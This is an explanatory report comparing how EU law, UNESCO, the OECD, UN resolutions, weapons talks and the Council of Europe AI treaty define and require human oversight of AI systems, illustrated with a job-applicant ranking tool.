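# Human oversight of AI systems: what international and European frameworks require

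## What do human agency and human oversight mean?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and have the power to intervene. Governments and international organisations ask for it where AI systems affect jobs, benefits or medical care. They often also ask for human agency, which is a person's ability to make informed choices about an AI system and not be governed by it. UNESCO recommends oversight, and EU law requires it. The texts differ on who should oversee a system, when they should do it, and whether they should monitor single decisions or the system as a whole.

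The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its guidance on the EU's AI Act of 2024, lists an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example of a high-risk AI system, the class subject to the Act's strictest duties. In a worked example, the Commission describes an agency whose system combines job requirements, occupational classifications and labour market data to rank candidates for each vacancy. Caseworkers use the rankings and may rely on them heavily because they have many applications to process. The Commission does not exempt this system from the high-risk class because the ranking directly affects which candidates the agency refers to employers.

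Five parties could oversee a tool that ranks job applicants. The recruiter sees one applicant or one shortlist at a time and can move a name up or down. The employer decides whether to use the tool and for which vacancies. The vendor can test it on thousands of past applications before selling it, and can change the model if the results look wrong. A works council, the elected body that represents employees in many European companies, does not deal with individual rankings but can question the employer's use of the tool. A regulator can demand the vendor's documents and order corrections.

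The recruiter here performs individual oversight, in which one or more assigned people watch a system operate or check its outputs. Regulators, auditors, courts, equality bodies and review boards exercise institutional oversight. People affected by a system, their representatives and the general public exercise public oversight. Collective oversight covers the institutional and public kinds, which both examine a system as a whole.

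The AI Act calls the vendor a provider and the employer a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own use is both. The recruiter, who works under the employer's authority, is normally neither, so the organisations hold the legal duties and one of them appoints a person to oversee the system.

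### Agency, oversight, review and control

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) define human agency as the capacity of individuals to make informed decisions. The fullest European account comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission set up in 2018. According to Pratesi and Siebert's *Human Agency and Oversight*, a handbook entry adapted from the group's guidelines, users should have the knowledge and tools to understand an AI system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to assess or challenge it themselves. They add that designers should not exploit subconscious processes to manipulate or condition people. The central principle, they write, is a person's right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

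In the hiring case, both the applicant's and the recruiter's agency are at stake. The applicant needs to know that a system is ranking candidates and to have a way to contest the result. The recruiter needs to understand the ranking well enough to disagree with it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, notes that some authors use "agency" only for an operator's real authority to override a system, which here would be the recruiter's. But an applicant who never learns that software ranked her cannot contest the result, even if the recruiter is confident and has full authority to override it.

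EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts a working definition of human oversight that requires at least one human operator to be actively involved, monitor the system's operations, evaluate its decisions, and be able to intervene. This covers only oversight by individuals, so a works council or a regulator would fall outside it. The EDPS also distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, terms that lawmakers often treat as the same. Oversight is "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. It is "effective" when that involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm or promoting fairness. The definitions overlap a good deal, but the second puts more weight on results, which a test of oversight would have to measure.

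Human review is narrower than human oversight. A person re-examines a particular decision, before or after it takes effect, as when a rejected job applicant asks the employer to reconsider. Someone can review a decision without monitoring the system, and vice versa.

Control is the power to determine what an AI system does, including the power to change it or switch it off. Researchers also use the term "meaningful human control", which Pratesi and Siebert take to imply that machines should not make morally consequential decisions without appropriate control by responsible humans. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC treat control and oversight separately, with a document on the controllability of AI systems and another project on human oversight.

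Organisations can easily set up oversight without control by accident. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Even formal power may not be enough. The EDPS observes that operators hesitate to override a system when they fear the consequences of being wrong or feel less qualified than the software.

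### The 2019 guidelines and their three modes

Most European discussion of oversight still uses vocabulary that the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI popularised. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed ten requirements for AI systems, including "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" and "Respect for Human Autonomy". The draft received more than 500 comments. The group presented the final text in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises its seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". Later documents repeat this pairing, which seems to have come from merging the two draft headings.

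The group named three ways to arrange oversight, and Pratesi and Siebert reproduce its definitions closely.

- **Human-in-the-loop** is the capability for a person to intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. In the hiring case, the recruiter could step in on every applicant.
- **Human-on-the-loop** is the capability for a person to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation. Someone helps to settle what the ranking takes into account, then watches how it behaves and steps in when something looks wrong.
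- **Human-in-command** is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. The employer might keep the tool away from senior posts, give recruiters a set amount of discretion, make sure that they can override a ranking, or drop the tool altogether.

Only the definition of human-on-the-loop mentions design. Human-in-the-loop applies only during use, because there are no decision cycles to interrupt before then. Human-in-command also covers the earlier choice of whether to use the system at all, but it gives the people in command no role in building it.

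Later summaries have changed these meanings. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published on the legal commentary site In Principle, describes human-on-the-loop as ongoing monitoring and leaves out the design stage. The term is now commonly used this way, to mean that a person monitors the system and intervenes when needed, without taking part in each decision. A company that relies on a recent summary may never learn that the original definition included the design stage, when mistakes are easiest to fix. The Spanish government's data portal datos.gob.es (2026) describes human-in-the-loop as a person validating or correcting the AI's suggestion before anyone acts on it, whereas the expert group asked only that a person be able to intervene. A recruiter who could open any of 2,000 files but opens none would meet the expert group's 2019 definition but not the Spanish one.

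The group also made two demands that get less attention than the modes. The first is that public enforcers must be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandates, which adds institutional oversight to a scheme that otherwise concerns the people who build or run a system. The second is that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs. This makes sense for a system too fast for anyone to follow, but the group did not specify how much more testing or governance is needed. Nor did it say that an employer may test less because a recruiter looks at every case, which would be a poor inference wherever the recruiter cannot see the kind of fault that a test would find.

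In July 2020 the group followed the guidelines with a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. Pratesi and Siebert count 19 questions in it about agency and oversight.

### Before and after deployment

Deployment is when an organisation starts using a system on real cases. Before deployment, the provider can test the system on data with known answers, an outside body can assess it, and the employer can decline to buy it. After deployment, a person can check outputs as they appear, and auditors can review past decisions. The AI Act uses the term "post-market monitoring" for the provider's own work of collecting experience from systems in use to spot any need for correction.

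The EDPS accepts that oversight can take place before deployment but focuses on real-time oversight, which it considers potentially the most consequential because an operator can still stop an output before it takes effect. This argument is strong when a single output is dangerous, such as a wrong diagnosis, but weaker when the fault is a pattern visible only across thousands of outputs.

EU law also leans towards oversight in use. Article 14 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Under Recital 73 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 73*), the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before placing the system on the market. But designing a system so that people can oversee it later is a different task from examining it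 for faults beforehand, and a vendor could give the ranking tool an excellent override button without ever checking whom it ranks last.

### Which texts bind whom

How much any of these requirements matters in practice depends on the kind of document it sits in.

A treaty binds the states and organisations that ratify it. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state without the need for national laws to implement it. An EU directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own national laws. A recommendation is not binding, but it can carry political weight and shape later law. A technical standard is a detailed specification that companies follow by choice, unless a law or contract requires them to.

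Most governments' early efforts on AI were non-binding. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, Nathalie Smuha contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere mostly issued. Smuha had earlier coordinated the High-Level Expert Group, whose own guidelines are also non-binding. Recital 27 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls them "seven non-binding ethical principles". A recital is a paragraph of a law's preamble. Courts use it to interpret the articles, but it creates no duty of its own.

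Standards are voluntary under the AI Act, but providers have a legal reason to follow them. As Smuha explains, a system that follows a harmonised standard, one written by a European standards body at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard for human oversight has been slow to arrive. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), described the relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, as still under development. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites late standards among the reasons compliance had been more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

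### Bias, group disparity and discrimination

Detecting bias is one of the main things lawmakers hope oversight will do. The expert group's 2018 draft defined bias as a prejudice for or against something or somebody that may result in unfair decisions, and named unbalanced training data as a predominant way it enters a system. Overseers can look for signs of possible bias by measuring group disparities, which are differences in outcomes or error rates between groups, because nobody can directly measure a prejudice inside a ranking model.

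Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the ranking system, and it selects 300 of the men and 240 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, a gap of 6 percentage points, so a woman's chance of selection is four fifths of a man's (0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8). A recruiter who opens one file at a time does not see this difference between the groups.

Those figures do not show whether the system makes more mistakes about women. Even if it selects only qualified people, that depends on how many men and women are qualified. If 400 of the men and 320 of the women are qualified, it has passed over 100 qualified men and 80 qualified women, or 25% of each group, so the error rates are equal although the outcomes differ. If 400 of each are qualified, it has passed over 25% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women. The selection rates are the same in both cases, so only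 someone with separate information about who was qualified could tell them apart. That information may also be tainted if it comes from past recruiters' judgements.

Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion, and a disparity is at most evidence for it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 refers to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, so prohibited discrimination is only one possible effect of bias. Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The equality directives don't set a ratio at which a gap becomes unlawful, so a ratio of 0.8 might be lawful in one company and unlawful in another. Equal selection rates also don't prove that an employer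 has obeyed the law. If the system selected 30% of each group but marked down one applicant because she was pregnant, she would have a claim for direct discrimination that the group figures would not reveal.

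## How do UNESCO, the OECD and the United Nations define human oversight?

UNESCO goes furthest beyond oversight by individuals among the global bodies that have written about human oversight of AI. Its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) extends the term to "inclusive public oversight" but doesn't define that phrase. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, and the UN General Assembly both call for human oversight but give the public no role in it.

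UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, addresses its Recommendation to member states, both as regulators and as users of AI. The Recommendation also offers ethical guidance to companies and anyone else involved in building or running AI systems. States apply it "on a voluntary basis", but UNESCO's constitution obliges them to report what they have done about its recommendations, even if they have done nothing.

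The Recommendation covers an AI system's whole life cycle, from research and design to dismantling. It does not limit oversight to the period of use, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act emphasises.

### Responsibility first, then oversight

In paragraph 35, the core of its text on human oversight, UNESCO begins by saying that states should make sure ethical and legal responsibility can be attributed to a person or an "existing" legal entity, such as a company, at every stage of an AI system's life. Because the entity must be an "existing" one, an employer cannot blame a discriminatory ranking on the software as if the software were a legal person. In a later paragraph, UNESCO says explicitly that AI systems should not have legal personality.

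In the second sentence of the paragraph, UNESCO concludes from the first that human oversight means both individual oversight and "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". UNESCO does not explain why this follows, but the hiring case suggests a reason. The vendor chose the training data for the ranking tool, the employer chose the vacancies, and the recruiter acted on the list. If responsibility can rest with any of them, watching the recruiter is not enough, and someone outside has to be able to examine what the vendor and the employer did.

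That argument is sensible, but responsibility and public oversight do not guarantee each other. A state could make the vendor fully liable in court for a discriminatory ranking without letting the public check anything, or open the tool to public inspection without making anyone liable. Responsibility concerns who answers for a harm, usually after it happens, and a liable company may have nobody overseeing the system before then.

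### What "inclusive public oversight" leaves open

"Public oversight" can mean oversight by members of the public or by a public authority, such as a state body that supervises accountants. This report would call the second institutional oversight. The word "inclusive" suggests the first meaning, since it would be an odd way to describe a regulator, but UNESCO does not say which it means.

Paragraph 47, on participation in AI governance generally, comes closest to listing participants. UNESCO names governments, researchers, the media, companies, equality bodies, anti-discrimination monitors and youth groups, among others, and asks for meaningful participation by marginalised people. The list is open-ended but does not name trade unions or works councils. UNESCO does not connect it to paragraph 35, so a government could let all these groups help draft an AI strategy and still deny that any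 of them oversees a particular system.

Paragraph 35 gives the public no powers either. Other paragraphs of the UNESCO text supply some of the means that oversight would need:

- Paragraph 39 links transparency to public scrutiny. Where a system seriously threatens human rights, transparency may require its owner to share code or datasets.
- Paragraph 43 asks for audit, impact assessment and protection for whistle-blowers, and for systems designed so that auditors can trace how they work.
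- Paragraph 50 asks that impact assessments facilitate citizen participation, and paragraph 51 that developers test risky systems before release.

With these, a union that suspected that the ranking tool marked women down could make a fair case for seeing the selection rates, and perhaps the data behind them. But it could not use anything in paragraph 35 to make the employer change the tool or stop using it.

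Paragraph 38 of the UNESCO text says that people, such as rejected applicants, should have access to the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms. They should also be able to put their case to a designated member of staff "able to review and correct the decision". This gives the human reviewer an explicit power to change the outcome, but the reviewer works for the organisation that made the decision and handles one applicant's case at a time.

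The phrase "as appropriate" is also ambiguous. It could apply to whether public oversight happens at all, or only to what form it takes. The first reading leaves governments a great deal of freedom, since they could decide that a recruitment tool needs no public oversight and still comply with the text. UNESCO more likely meant this reading, because the second would require some public oversight of every AI system, even a spam filter.

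Paragraph 11 slightly limits that freedom. When principles conflict, UNESCO wants states to assess the context, apply proportionality and, typically, consult a broad range of stakeholders. A government would therefore normally have to consult some members of the public before deciding to exclude the public.

UNESCO says in paragraph 39 that public scrutiny can reduce discrimination as well as corruption. In paragraph 29, it separately asks everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle to make reasonable efforts against biased outcomes, and it calls for an effective remedy. But neither paragraph gives a method for finding bias. To find a gap between men's and women's selection rates, for example, someone has to hold data on applicants' sex, calculate the rates and show them to people who can act. UNESCO's paragraph on oversight doesn't assign any of these tasks.

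### Ceding control and keeping the last word

In paragraph 36, UNESCO accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works well, but says "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". An employer could therefore let the ranking tool reject the bottom half of the applicants with no recruiter involved, so long as people had chosen that arrangement and remained accountable for it. Such an arrangement is closest to human-in-command and far from human-in-the-loop.

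UNESCO does not say which contexts count as limited or which humans decide. In the hiring case, the employer decides and the applicants are affected by the decision, so a choice that respects the employer's agency can reduce the applicants' agency.

Under the rule that AI can never replace "ultimate human responsibility", a recruiter who approves 400 rankings a day is formally responsible for them but controls very little. If the employer can blame the recruiter whenever something goes wrong, the rule protects the employer more than the applicant. UNESCO partly addresses this in paragraph 42, where it states that responsibility should match each party's role in the system's life cycle. The vendor would then be responsible for the training data, the employer for the workload, and the recruiter for what a recruiter could reasonably have noticed.

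UNESCO asks for more when a decision is understood to be irreversible, hard to reverse, or a matter of life and death. In those cases, "final human determination should apply" under paragraph 26, which is part of the principle of proportionality rather than the section on oversight.

UNESCO's "final human determination" is stricter than the European expert group's human-in-the-loop, because a person has to make the final decision. But UNESCO does not define the term or specify how much time, information or competence the person needs, so a caseworker who confirms the software's choice in ten seconds has, in a literal sense, made the final determination.

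The rule's scope is also uncertain. Rejection of a job application is hard to reverse once the employer has filled the post, which would bring the ranking tool under paragraph 26. The employer would probably reply that the applicant can apply elsewhere. Decisions to deport someone or to remove a child from a family fit the wording more clearly.

Paragraphs 26 and 36 of the UNESCO text differ slightly on life and death decisions. Under paragraph 36, people should not cede such decisions to AI systems "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions, while paragraph 26 mentions none. The difference would matter for an implanted defibrillator that used AI to recognise a dangerous heart rhythm, since the patient could die before a doctor confirmed the shock. Paragraph 36 could allow the device. Under paragraph 26, its makers would have to argue that a doctor made the final determination when implanting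 it, which is a very strained reading of the phrase.

### The OECD Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI and came two years before UNESCO's. The OECD asked "AI actors" to respect human rights and democratic values, and to support this with safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The phrase seems to mean that a person can make the decision or take it back from the machine.

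The OECD has since revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, and in May 2024 it changed the wording on human involvement. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) now gives "capacity for human agency and oversight" as its example of a safeguard. The first requirement in the European guidelines of 2019 also pairs human agency with oversight.

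The OECD's 2024 phrase is broader than the 2019 one and, in one way, weaker. Someone who monitors a system and can step in provides oversight without determining any particular outcome, so an arrangement in which nobody makes the individual decisions fits the 2024 text more easily. The OECD now also asks that safeguards address use outside a system's intended purpose and misuse, whether intentional or not. For example, a hospital might rank nurses with a tool that a vendor built to rank warehouse staff. A recruiter who checks each output may see nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the choice of tool, so someone also has to monitor how customers use it.

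The OECD's 2024 text also calls for mechanisms, where appropriate, that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This amounts to control as well as oversight, and it is more concrete than anything in UNESCO's paragraph 35.

Both versions introduce human involvement with "such as", which makes it an example of a safeguard rather than a separate requirement. Safeguards should also suit the context and the state of the art, so a company has several grounds for arguing that a particular system needs little oversight.

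The OECD's principles do not provide for collective oversight, partly because of how the OECD defines its terms. "AI actors" play an active role in a system's life and include the organisations and people that deploy or operate it. "Stakeholders" include these actors and everyone the system affects. The OECD addresses its safeguards to the actors. They should give applicants information that lets them challenge an output, which supports individual agency, and companies should cooperate with stakeholders on managing risk where appropriate. Neither provision lets a works council or a group of applicants examine the ranking tool as a whole.

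The Principles nevertheless have wide political support. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* page lists 47 jurisdictions that have endorsed them, including the European Union. In June 2019, leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from the original text.

### The General Assembly and the G7

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first general resolution on AI, without a vote in March 2024. It covers only non-military AI. The steps it encourages include "promoting human oversight", with examples such as the review of automated decisions, human alternatives to them, and redress for people they harm. These remedies address individual decisions, and most apply once a system is in use. They could let an applicant ask for a human decision, but the resolution does not mention anyone who would compare how the system treats men and women.

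In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments commit to promote "robust human oversight" of AI in compliance with international law but do not define "robust". In August 2025 the Assembly made human oversight one of the subjects of a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that cannot issue rules. These Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but they show that governments with very different political systems will accept the term. Accepting it may be easier while governments do not have to agree on what it means.

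The Group of Seven (G7), made up of seven large industrial democracies and the EU, took a different approach in its Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023. The voluntary code is for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, and none of its eleven actions requires human oversight. Instead, the G7 asks developers to find and reduce risks before and during deployment, partly through "independent external testing", and to publish what their systems can and cannot do.

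An outside tester who examines a model before release provides some institutional oversight, though it isn't called that. The tester has no authority to stop the release, because the code lets the developer release the model whatever the tests find. The G7's emphasis on testing may still reveal more bias than the Assembly's emphasis on review, because a tester can run thousands of cases through a model and compare the results by group, while a reviewer sees only the decisions that somebody has complained about.

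### Human control of weapons

States have argued about human control of autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and repeated this demand in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The treaty's expert group used a softer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Russia argued at the same meeting that each state should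 choose its own forms of control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon. The report's description of an autonomous weapon, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), depends on whether the weapon is capable of engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On a literal reading, a weapon with a supervisor who can stop it would still qualify if it could also fire without one.

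Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the convention's parties nevertheless ended their review conference on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, because the convention works by consensus and the United States and Russia were opposed. The expert group instead has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. One campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

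The United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. According to China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Requiring involvement is also weaker than requiring control, because an officer who passes on a target list is involved in the decision to strike even without the authority to change the list.

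### The Manchester Compact proposal

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham's worry is that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office proposes a "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants the G20 to agree during its presidency in 2027. It would rest on four guardrails:

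- AI does what people want, and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

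The first guardrail comes close to defining human oversight in plain English, but "we" could mean a company's engineers, a government or all of humanity. Burnham adds that elected governments should shape AI's future, which suggests a large role for the state. The independent experts in the third guardrail would add outside checks, and the public would receive information but have no power to act on it. None of the four guardrails mentions bias or discrimination.

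The proposal has no legal force, and its technical content is still to come. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

| Text | Who oversees | What | When | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Individuals and, "as appropriate", an undefined public | AI systems in general; a person makes the final decision in the gravest cases | Any stage of a system's life | Voluntary; states must report on what they do |
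| OECD Principles, as revised in 2024 | Those who build, deploy or operate a system | The system and its misuse | Any stage of a system's life | Not binding |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265, 2024 | Not specified | Automated decisions that affect people | Mainly in use | Not binding |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Developers and outside testers, without the term "oversight" | The most advanced AI systems | Before and during deployment | Voluntary |
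| Expert report on autonomous weapons, 2026, as its chair describes it to the United Nations | People acting for a state; Russia wants each state to choose the form | Use of autonomous weapons | In use; states disagree on how continuously | Not binding; states will choose the form of a future instrument later |
| Manchester Compact, as the Prime Minister's Office proposes it | An undefined "we", with independent experts checking developers | Mainly the most advanced AI models | Not specified | None; a proposal for the G20 in 2027 |

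## Does the Council of Europe's AI treaty require human oversight?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on artificial intelligence requires states to have "oversight" of AI systems, but none of its articles mentions human oversight. That term appears only in the Explanatory Report, a non-binding commentary published with the treaty. Early drafts gave people a right to have a person review an AI system's decision, but the negotiators removed this right. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. Once in force, the treaty will bind the states that ratify it, unlike the texts of UNESCO, the OECD and the UN General Assembly.

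### Who can join and what the treaty leaves out

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and the first states signed it in Vilnius that September. The Convention is open for signature by Council of Europe members, the EU, and eleven other states that took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel (Explanatory Report, Council of Europe, 2024). Once the treaty is in force, the Committee of Ministers can invite other countries to join if every party agrees.

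The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. No EU member state had signed separately. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Bosnia and Herzegovina did so on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member, the treaty still needed three more ratifications at the end of October, at least two of them from members.

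The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A vendor could therefore develop a tool for ranking job applicants without being subject to the treaty. Once the vendor offers the tool to customers, however, the drafters expect its design and development to comply in principle too.

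States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, states must "address risks and impacts" and declare how they will do so. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act. A public employment agency that ranks jobseekers would fall directly under the treaty, but a private employer using the same software could face different rules in Norway and Ukraine.

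### Autonomy, oversight and procedural safeguards

Article 7 requires states to have measures that respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The drafters explain in the Explanatory Report that autonomy requires people to have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives without losing their agency, which is the capacity to form an opinion and act on it. This resembles the concept of human agency in the European guidelines, but it gives a jobseeker no specific entitlement. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the drafters do not mention any possibility of refusing a decision-making process in which a public authority uses AI.

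Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The drafters define oversight as the mechanisms, processes and frameworks for monitoring, evaluating and guiding AI activities. Their examples include audits, certification, data protection authorities, equality bodies, bias detection tools and public consultations. Most of these are institutional oversight, though public consultation is closer to public oversight. A few other examples, such as ethical guidelines and awareness programmes, are hardly oversight because they involve no monitoring. A state could meet Article 8 by having an equality body audit the employment agency's tool every year, even if no caseworker could change a ranking.

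Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, sharply distinguishes "oversight" in Article 8, interpreted as supervision by institutions, from "human oversight", in which a person reviews, validates or overrules individual outputs. The distinction fits most of the drafters' examples, but it is slightly too sharp. In paragraph 65 of the Explanatory Report, the drafters encourage states to ensure effective oversight mechanisms, "including human oversight", and a footnote links the concept to human determination and human agency. They evidently saw human oversight as one form that Article 8 oversight could take. But they only encouraged it, so a state can comply without it.

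Article 15 comes closest to protecting the individual jobseeker. It applies where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights", and each state decides which systems meet that threshold. People affected must then have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" in line with the international and national law that applies to that state. Stoyanova objects to the threshold because human rights law generally requires remedies for even minor interferences, and the seriousness of the interference affects only how strong the remedy must be.

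The main passage on human oversight is the drafters' comment on this article, in paragraph 103. The drafters write that where a system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", including review of the decision by a person beforehand or afterwards. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to its operator. The people overseeing it should have the necessary competence, training and authority. Recital 73 of the EU's AI Act, which is also non-binding, contains almost the same wording.

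The drafters also say that Article 15 keeps *existing* guarantees available and effective when AI is involved. If national law already entitles a jobseeker to a decision by a caseworker, the state has to preserve that entitlement when the agency introduces its ranking tool. Without that entitlement in national law, Article 15 helps her much less. The agency could offer written reasons and a way to complain to a regulator, and the article would not clearly require a caseworker to review her file.

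### How the right to human review disappeared

The Council initially took a stronger position. In a December 2020 study of whether a treaty was feasible, its Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence called "sufficient human control and oversight" essential to human rights and noted that existing law did not explicitly guarantee it. According to Stoyanova, the committee also held in that study that people should in principle be able to choose not to interact with an AI system, and to avoid AI-informed decisions that could significantly affect their lives. Amoroso writes that a year later the committee proposed that the treaty include, "as a minimum", a right to human review of decisions that public bodies take with AI.

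A successor body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, ran the negotiations. Its chair's first draft, the "zero draft" of June 2022, included a right to human review and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a person instead of a machine. The published drafts show how the negotiators dropped each provision.

| Draft | Review of a decision by a person | Option of dealing with a person | Notice that one is dealing with AI |
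|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, June 2022 | A right | Where appropriate | A right |
| Revised zero draft, January 2023 | A right | Where appropriate | A right |
| Consolidated working draft, July 2023 | No right | Where appropriate | A right |
| Draft of December 2023 | Its "importance" recognised, in brackets | No mention | A right |
| Final text, March 2024 | No mention | No mention | States "seek to ensure" it, as appropriate |

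Brackets in a draft treaty usually mark wording that the negotiators have not agreed on. In the last round, they deleted the bracketed words without replacing them.

Stoyanova shows that the July 2023 draft, besides changing human review, removed the concept of an "AI subject", to whom earlier drafts had given several specific rights, and stopped regulating private companies directly. The right to human review may therefore have been dropped as part of a general shift from rights for individuals to duties for states. That shift would suit a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion over how to carry them out.

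This explanation does not account for the last deletion. The bracketed words from December 2023 would only have recognised that human review or oversight was important, without giving anyone a right. Some negotiators apparently did not want even that in the treaty.

### Reported reasons and objections

No official record identifies them, because the drafting group met behind closed doors. Amoroso calls this a departure from the Council's usual practice. Stoyanova gives evidence that it was normal. The Council rejected a proposal in the 1960s to publish its negotiating records, and it has issued explanatory reports instead. When Stoyanova asked about the AI negotiations in 2025, the committee's secretariat replied that states' positions were not open to the public.

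Amoroso, relying on a 2024 Euractiv report by Luca Bertuzzi, writes that states outside the Council insisted on weakening what became Article 15. The most prominent of them, the United States, reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. Critics believed the Council had accepted weaker safeguards in exchange for signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

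The evidence for this account is thin. It consists of journalism and critics' commentary, and Stoyanova warns that the influence of individual states is difficult to document. All four countries signed the treaty, which is consistent with a bargain but doesn't prove there was one. None had ratified it by late October 2026, so if there was a bargain, the Council has so far gained little from it.

Two of the Council's own institutions objected to the omission. On 13 March 2024, as the negotiations were ending, its Commissioner for Human Rights called for an "explicit safeguard" of the right to human review of automated decisions. In April the Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, unanimously urged the Committee of Ministers to add a reference to human review to Article 15. The ministers adopted the treaty in May without that reference.

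### Can the Explanatory Report create a duty?

Paragraph 103 would matter more if states had to read Article 15 in line with it. Amoroso examines whether they do using the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out how to interpret treaties. Under its Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under its Article 32, an interpreter may use supplementary material, such as preparatory work, only to confirm that meaning or to settle it when the first reading is ambiguous, obscure or manifestly unreasonable.

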